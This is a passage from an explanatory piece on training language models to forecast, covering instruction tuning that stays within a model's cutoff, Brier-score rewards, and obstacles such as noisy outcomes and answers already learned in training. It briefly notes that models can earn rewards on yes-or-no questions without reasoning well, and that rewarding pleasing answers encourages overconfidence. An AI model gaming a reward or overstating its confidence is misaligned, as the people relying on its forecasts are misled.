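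Instruction tuning can also bring in information from after the cutoff. For example, one version of talkie tended to write listicles because Claude models had helped to train it. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) avoids this by limiting instruction tuning, too, to text from before each model's cutoff. In it, Yan and colleagues take questions and answers from each year's documents, and allow these to contain only words from the source document and common connecting words.

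Developers could also reward accurate forecasts directly. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for doing this on a large scale and cite experiments in which reinforcement learning improved forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to the event, so this reward doesn't encourage overconfidence the way a reward for pleasing answers can.

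Lee and colleagues describe three difficulties. First, outcomes are noisy and similar events are rare. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21 and a forecast of 0.5 has 0.25, where lower is better. But whenever the event happens, the forecast of 0.5 gets the better score. Second, models can earn rewards on yes-or-no questions without reasoning well. Third, models can't learn to forecast from questions whose answers were already learned in training, which rules out most past events. Lee and colleagues suggest using events that a model recalls poorly, or inventing events.

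The problem with known answers is especially serious for long forecasts. A model trained on text up to 2022 can't receive a reward for a five-year forecast until 2027. Developers could instead train a model on text up to 2017 and reward its forecasts for 2022, which would give it practice at five-year forecasts. But they would still have very few separate five-year periods to use, and they would be rewarding answers about events, not whole posts.
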